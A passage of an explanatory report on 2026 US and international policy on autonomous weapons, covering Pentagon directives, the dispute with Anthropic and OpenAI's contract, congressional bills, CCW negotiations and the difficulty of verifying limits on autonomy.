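British policy is similarly vague. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and leaves officials to decide how much. The Ministry of Defence's main rulebook on AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) of November 2024, covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems, which the American Directive leaves out. JSP 936 requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and requires more senior approval for riskier projects, but it is less specific than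 the American procedure about who must approve an autonomous weapon.

### Cuts to testing and oversight

The Directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office approves test plans for major programmes, sets standards for collecting data once a weapon is in use, and can order more tests after a software update. The military services run most of the trials but also want the weapons, so the office exists partly to object when a service tests too little.

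In May 2025 Hegseth, who regarded some of the office's work as redundant, ordered it to shrink by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The services could still fly as many trials as before, but fewer people outside them would be able to notice when a programme skipped tests, as the Osprey's did.

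For a report of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including software to identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. It asked about six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once troops had it.

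Most teams had taken at least the first steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the 2021 memo is guidance rather than a binding instruction. So the survey does not prove that any project broke the Directive, and ten projects are too few to represent all 300. The staffing shortage is more worrying. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI Division to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Project officials said that more access to people who knew the guidelines would help them.

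### The demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". He also instructed the Pentagon to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reads the order as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

The memorandum keeps the law as a limit. The law of war, for example, forbids attacks directed at civilians with any weapon. But no American statute specifies how much human control an autonomous weapon needs. That standard comes from the Directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite, so uses that policy does not permit today could later be allowed as "lawful."

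Anthropic, which already supplied the Pentagon with its Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed the limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as Transformer reported. But he also thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The company had also reportedly made a pitch in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones.

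Transformer supports the reliability claim by comparing the models to Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo collected data over millions of miles and tested its cars under human supervision for years, yet they still drive only in carefully mapped places. Nobody has done the same for general-purpose models on a battlefield. This argument rests on missing evidence, since neither side has published failure rates for a frontier model in a weapon. But the Directive puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to field a weapon, so by that standard Amodei's position was reasonable.

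The Pentagon could accept that the models are unreliable today and still reject Anthropic's terms, because its argument is about who should set limits on military use. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. On this view, Congress and elected leaders set the limits on war, commanders answer for keeping to them, and a supplier should not add its own. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, later made this general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

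That argument is strongest against a company that could switch off a service in the middle of an operation, and weaker against a restriction both sides agreed to in advance, because commanders can plan around it. The Pentagon could also have bought models for autonomous weapons from another company and kept Claude for other work.

### The supply-chain designation and OpenAI's contract

On 27 February 2026 Hegseth instead ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress created this kind of label mainly to exclude suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on government systems. The label can bar a company from working for other contractors as well as from selling directly to the government. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic in February and March unprecedented.

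Anthropic went to court in March, and a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Pentagon's action later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation based on a different statute. Both rulings applied only while the cases continued and did not decide whether the government had acted lawfully.

Hours after Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement had a seemingly similar limit that ruled out using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". But its promise of human control applies "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so that promise may rule out very little.

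OpenAI also relied on a technical barrier. It would provide its models only through data centres, not on "edge devices", meaning computers inside drones and other equipment. Jamming can cut a weapon's link to a data centre, so a large model that runs only there cannot dependably steer the weapon in the last seconds of an attack.

It does much less to prevent the model from choosing targets beforehand. Anthropic rejected the distinction for this reason, according to reporting in *The Atlantic* that Transformer cites, since networks can connect drones to data centres while the link lasts. A source who knew about the negotiations made a similar point to *The Verge*. The source also doubted OpenAI's plan to monitor use with classifiers, because they could not tell whether a person had really reviewed a target before a strike and OpenAI could not use them to block uses the government considered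 legal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the company does not "get to make operational decisions".

The two companies' terms therefore differ more in who makes the final decision than in the uses they name. Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even to uses the government considered lawful. OpenAI left that question to the government and relied on the way it delivers its models. OpenAI has not published the full contract, so outsiders cannot be sure how restrictive its other terms are.

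Much of the military use of these models also fell outside the argument over autonomous weapons. Bloomberg News reported in June that Anthropic's tools were running on the Pentagon's classified networks and that American forces had used them in the war against Iran. NOTUS wrote that Claude had reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. As long as people approve the targets, this use does not breach Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, and the Directive does not cover it.

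Early in the war, American forces hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, reportedly because out-of-date data labelled the school as a military site. Neither account says that AI picked the target. But software using the same data would repeat the error, and a person who approves its output in a few seconds would probably miss it.

### The order to rewrite the Directive

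NSPM-11 also required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review the policy every year. As of early December, the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have issued an update without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version would contain. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI. It still requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, requires agencies to test them rigorously, and holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. Its definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", which is a demanding standard for machine-learning software. It also gave defence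 and intelligence officials 120 days to draw up standard methods for testing AI.

It does not, however, tell the Pentagon to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It calls for AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities", which would allow a commander to authorise an attack and let a machine choose the targets. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a system with a person only on the loop would qualify.

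The memorandum claims that rivals use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", a version of the old argument that authoritarian states will automate more recklessly. It gives no evidence for this claim but uses it as part of the case for speeding up American adoption.

EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It is right that much depends on how agencies apply the memorandum, which creates no rights enforceable in court. Horowitz is less worried about the update itself because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons for its own sake. That incentive is weaker for mistakes that appear only in war.

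### The counter-drone memorandum

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of systems that detect and stop drones. Drones had recently flown over American bases without permission, sometimes reportedly in coordinated groups. The Pentagon's announcement, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

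According to ExecutiveGov, an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. If an official has not acted after 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Officials must use test results and approvals from other parts of the government when commanders face the same threat. They must also give interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. They may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change has created a new risk.

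Hegseth issued a corrected version on 5 November, which refers to the danger of waiting as a "risk of inaction". Vincent (2026) found in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the changes mostly concerned which lawyers handle the paperwork. Components now send completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser. The new version also drops a sentence promising that a deputy general counsel would help coordinate fielding reviews.

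It is sensible to consider the harm caused by delay, because a base that waits six months for a working jammer goes six months without its protection, and an official who is blamed only for accidents has little reason to hurry. The memorandum also does not change the rules on when troops may use these systems. It authorises no breach of the law or compromise of public safety, and it counts a system as a success only once trained people can operate it lawfully and safely. Lawyers can also delay the start of the 10 days by insisting on proper information.

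But the memorandum makes refusing a system more trouble than approving it. An official with doubts has to write them down, sign them and expect a senior office to read them, so some officials will approve systems they would otherwise have sent back for more tests. A delay leaves one base without the system's protection for some weeks, whereas a fault that a hurried reviewer misses reaches every base that reuses the approval.

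Reusing test results raises the problem of distribution shift again. A system that works at a remote desert base may mistake light aircraft for drones at a base near a city. If officials treat "protecting a base" as the same use in both places, nobody has to repeat the safety review. The danger is small for a passive sensor or a hand-held jammer, but much greater for a gun or missile that fires automatically. Many automatic counter-drone weapons are also exempt from senior review under the Directive, because an operator supervises them and they defend bases by firing at objects. Their main checks are therefore the ones that the memorandum shortens.

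The people who test weapons may also start working more closely with the people who want them. Project Agincourt, Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, includes a new way of buying weapons that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment together. This could help engineers learn quickly from troops, but testers would have less independence when they found a reason to delay a weapon.

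### The Senate's proposed rules

Congress could write some of these safeguards into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence policy bill. The rules largely follow a proposal by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The text would also have the Pentagon "maximize uses" of these weapons.

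The bill would write the Directive's review process and its standard of human judgment into law. As Liang describes it, it would also require that:

- operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack
- a fail-safe mechanism allows manual control
- the weapon gives its controllers adequate data and keeps records of how it selected targets
- the Pentagon collects reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.

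The duty to allow supervision and intervention, if read strictly, requires much more than the Directive does. A radar-hunting munition could not comply once it had flown beyond its controllers' reach, and neither could a drone built to keep attacking after jamming cuts its link. A looser reading might accept a timer that ends the search automatically. The wording could therefore ban an important group of weapons or change very little, and the Pentagon would have good reason to prefer the looser reading.

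The incident reports might improve safety more than a stricter definition of judgment would. A shared record might have warned the Patriot crews about the classification errors found in earlier tests. Records of target selection would also help investigators, although for a learned classifier they may contain little more than an image and a score.

The bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. This would extend the test to decision-support software, which the Directive excludes, but the bill, like the Directive, doesn't define the phrase. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted.

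The bill makes the test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against enemies who adapt. In the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would also create a command for robotic systems with authority to run its own operational tests, which would make an independent check more important. In its version, the House of Representatives tells the Pentagon to update the Directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves more of the detail to the department.

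The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's bill never reached a full debate, because a motion to take it up on 14 July needed 60 votes and won 50, with 46 against (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). Committee staff began working on a compromise in September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) forecast no floor action before December and named the size of the defence budget and the conflict with Iran as the hardest disputes. Senator Tim Kaine told Defense Daily that he expected Congress to settle the policy bill and the defence spending bill together. The rules on autonomous weapons could therefore fail because of an unrelated dispute.

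Both bills expire on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers after winning the November elections. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee and could bring his rules back, but Trump could veto them. Until Congress passes a law, the Pentagon can revise its standard of human judgment by itself.

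## International rules on unpredictable weapons

Directive 3000.09 binds only American forces, while the law of war applies to every army. That law has no rules specifically for autonomous weapons, but it requires people to judge beforehand what an attack will do, which is hard if nobody can predict how the weapon will behave. Since 2014 governments have discussed adding rules on autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its existing protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

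### Why the law of war requires foresight

The rule of distinction allows commanders to attack only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Commanders must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target. They make these judgments before the attack, so its outcome alone does not determine whether they obeyed the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that these rules are harder to follow when people cannot easily predict or limit a weapon's effects, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

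Restricting the area where a poorly understood weapon operates makes it easier to judge, as the imaginary launcher drone shows. If the drone wrongly attacks 1% of civilian vehicles, it will make two wrongful attacks on average in an area with 200 of them, so its commander will probably keep it on the ground. If she knows only that the error rate is between 0.1% and 10%, the expected number of wrongful attacks is anywhere from 0.2 to 20, a range too wide to weigh sensibly against the value of one launcher. In a small wood with four civilian vehicles, the same uncertainty gives a range of 0.004 to 0.4, although 0.4 may still be too many.

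In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, the United States asked when a decision-maker may lawfully rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective. A sensible answer is that this depends on how often the machine has been wrong in similar conditions, as it would for the scouts and instruments commanders have long used to verify targets. The commander therefore needs test results from conditions like those she faces.

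Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers therefore have to consider a weapon's behavior further ahead than commanders do. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can assume that the bullet will go roughly where a soldier aims it, but the targets attacked by a weapon that uses a learned classifier depend on the landscape, enemy deception and the software version. The lawyer can approve such a weapon only for stated conditions, such as open sea far from shipping lanes, and a software update may invalidate the basis for that approval.

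States have not agreed on when a modified weapon needs a new review. France and the United States both listed this as unresolved at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Article 36 also does not require states to publish their reviews. Several military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, never joined the Protocol, though the American Directive still requires legal reviews.

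### The Red Cross proposal

Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the ICRC wants a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control, and anti-personnel ones, which are designed or used to attack people directly. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC's 2021 position would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require supervisors who can intervene in time.

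A ship's close-in gun would probably remain legal because it fires at missiles while its crew watches. A radar-hunting munition attacks a suitable type of target, but it might fail the supervision requirement once it had flown out of its operators' reach. A sentry robot that shot at intruders without a human decision would be illegal, no matter how accurate it was.

The ban on anti-personnel weapons is the easier one to apply, because a lawyer mainly needs to know what the weapon attacks. It also makes sense to treat people differently from equipment because, unlike a launcher, a soldier can stop being a lawful target within a second by dropping his rifle and raising his hands. Ukraine already has a similar national rule for the final stage of an attack.

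Unpredictability is a matter of degree, so a treaty would have to specify how much uncertainty is too much. Otherwise states could accept the same ban but demand very different amounts of testing. Depending on how strictly states read it, the ban might cover every weapon with a learned classifier or no weapons at all. The rule would work better if it applied to a weapon and its surroundings together, since the launcher drone may be predictable enough over an empty desert but not over a town.

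### The case against new rules

At the September meeting, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing argument for additional bans or restrictions. He argued that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that they could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) lists ways that autonomy could protect civilians, including more precise targeting and less need to fire immediately in self-defence. For example, an uncrewed vehicle can wait to see whether an approaching car is a threat because it has no crew to protect. The United States also told the UN in 2024 that a definition of autonomous weapons based on technical criteria might become obsolete as the technology advanced. At the September meeting, its delegate wanted governments to spell out how existing law applies to these weapons.

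The risk that criteria will become obsolete is a good objection to a treaty that bans, say, neural networks, but a much weaker one to limits on targets, area and time, which do not mention any technology. Existing law prohibits a commander from causing excessive harm, but it also leaves open the hardest question, which is how much testing justifies her belief that a weapon won't cause such harm. Each state decides that for itself, usually in secret.

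India and Türkiye have reservations, as do Russia and the United States. India told the September meeting that rules should not stigmatise new technologies or impede legitimate research, and asked for more time to deliberate. Türkiye had told the talks on 4 September, hours before the experts adopted their report, that it opposed using them as a step towards a binding treaty, according to a United Nations transcript.

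In September, China's delegate supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and hoped that members would agree on a mutually acceptable mandate by consensus. He did not say whether the rules should be binding. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions have matured, and she regards the ambiguity as calculated. If China kept to its narrow 2018 definition, the rules it supports would cover very few weapons.

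### What the experts agreed in September

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, it adopted a set of "elements" for a possible instrument, including a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons.

An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system would still count if a person had set the parameters of its targets. On the last day the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded how members understood the final version:

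- The test is what a system is capable of doing. The group considered wording based on a system's purpose or main function and did not adopt it.
- A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation.
- If people name only a class of targets and the system finds the members, the characterisation covers it.

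The distinction between a formation and a class closely matches the Pentagon's. The capability test appears broader, because the Pentagon looks at how a crew uses a weapon. Read literally, the test would cover a drone that normally waits for approval but has a mode that doesn't require it. It is less clear whether a drone that would first need a software update is "capable" of choosing targets.

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* criticises the negotiators for spending two years on whether to include the word "identify" while paying little attention to what it means to "select" a target. That meaning matters because selection separates an autonomous weapon from a decision-support system.

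The elements also require control and human judgment, and call for people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This comes close to a rule on predictability but lacks much of the detail that would make it effective. France's delegate listed gaps on reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, the technical content of tests, and accountability in practice. Two days before the report was adopted, Mexico had asked for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, as the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) records. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

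The elements are also not binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new obligations and do not require constant, direct human control.

### The UN vote and the Geneva conference

On 29 October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Two of the five opponents are democracies, so opposition was not limited to authoritarian states.

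Support had grown since 2025, when 156 states backed a weaker resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. That resolution asked CCW members only to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". But General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states, and a majority in the Assembly cannot instruct the CCW, where a single objection can block a decision.

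CCW members met in Geneva for five days in November. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted the work done in one year. Early on 21 November, members agreed on two years. Anews reports that the experts will develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether to make it a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that members chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

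Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because members have moved from discussing elements of an instrument to developing one, but may finish in late 2028 with a non-binding document.

Press accounts differ on who prevented a stronger mandate. In Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), advocacy groups mainly blame Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports opposition from the United States and Russia. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, names the United States "among others". The article also reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry announcement that members had agreed to begin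 drafting an instrument.

Automatic transcripts of the September meetings, which are not official UN records, support a broader explanation. Russia opposed new limits, Türkiye opposed a binding treaty, India wanted to keep deliberating, and the United States said the experts needed more time, probably several more years. Any of them could have blocked the word "negotiate". But these statements came before the conference, so they do not show who objected to the word on the final night.

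States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Governments did so for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. Even states that willingly accept a limit may abandon it if a dangerous neighbour has never accepted it.

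### Why autonomy is hard to verify

An agreement would ease the competition most if each state could see that its rivals were keeping to it. In the race models, everyone is better off with more safety, but each side gains by secretly cutting its own. Inspectors checking a limit on autonomy would have much less to count than Cold War inspectors, who could count missiles and silos.

A drone might be programmed to fire only when its software classifies the target as a launcher and an operator has approved the attack. An engineer can remove the approval requirement in a minute, and the army can send the new software to thousands of drones overnight without changing how they look.

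Random inspections would work if the software stayed the same. If 1% of an army's drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the army could install the software after the inspectors left. They could return and compare a digital fingerprint of each drone's software with that of the approved version, which would reveal a change without exposing the code. Someone would still have to examine the approved version first. Türkiye has said that the experts' report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. Other countries have reason to agree, since a rival who studies the software can look for ways to fool it.

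Even with complete access to the software, inspectors could not always tell whether a missile counts as autonomous, because the same missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how a crew uses it. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) makes this point about a tank-hunting missile. Inspectors would also have to find out what the operator knew and intended.

Physical evidence can sometimes rule out human approval of a target. Captured Russian V2U drones had no equipment for an operator to control them, so nobody could have approved their targets during the flight. A drone with a working radio may still attack without an operator's approval, so finding a radio does not prove that anyone approved the target.

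### Measures that need less inspection

**Incident hotlines.** If two countries' drones exchange fire on a disputed border, a hotline lets one government tell the other that it did not order the attack and is withdrawing its aircraft. The other government can verify the withdrawal by watching the aircraft, without inspecting their software. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. A call can't stop an exchange that lasts seconds, so a hotline is useful only if both sides leave time before retaliating on a larger scale. The other side also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

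A government could publish its test standards for autonomous weapons, including how many trials a weapon must pass, how realistic they must be and which updates require new ones. Rivals could not confirm that it followed the standards, but allies and buyers could demand the evidence, and its own legislators could ask why a programme had fallen short. Armies would have good reason to keep the detailed results secret, since an enemy could use a list of untested conditions to decide when to attack. This measure has some support even among states wary of a treaty. At the September meeting, the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their legal obligations, and India wanted to share best practices.

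Radar and satellites can show where an armed drone flies more easily than whether a person approved its target. Two rivals could therefore agree to keep all armed drones at least 20 kilometres from a disputed border, without determining which ones are autonomous. Similarly, the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea restricted dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks by their ships and aircraft without requiring weapons inspections. But a border zone would also exclude remotely piloted armed drones, and a country that relies on them to watch for an invasion may refuse to agree.
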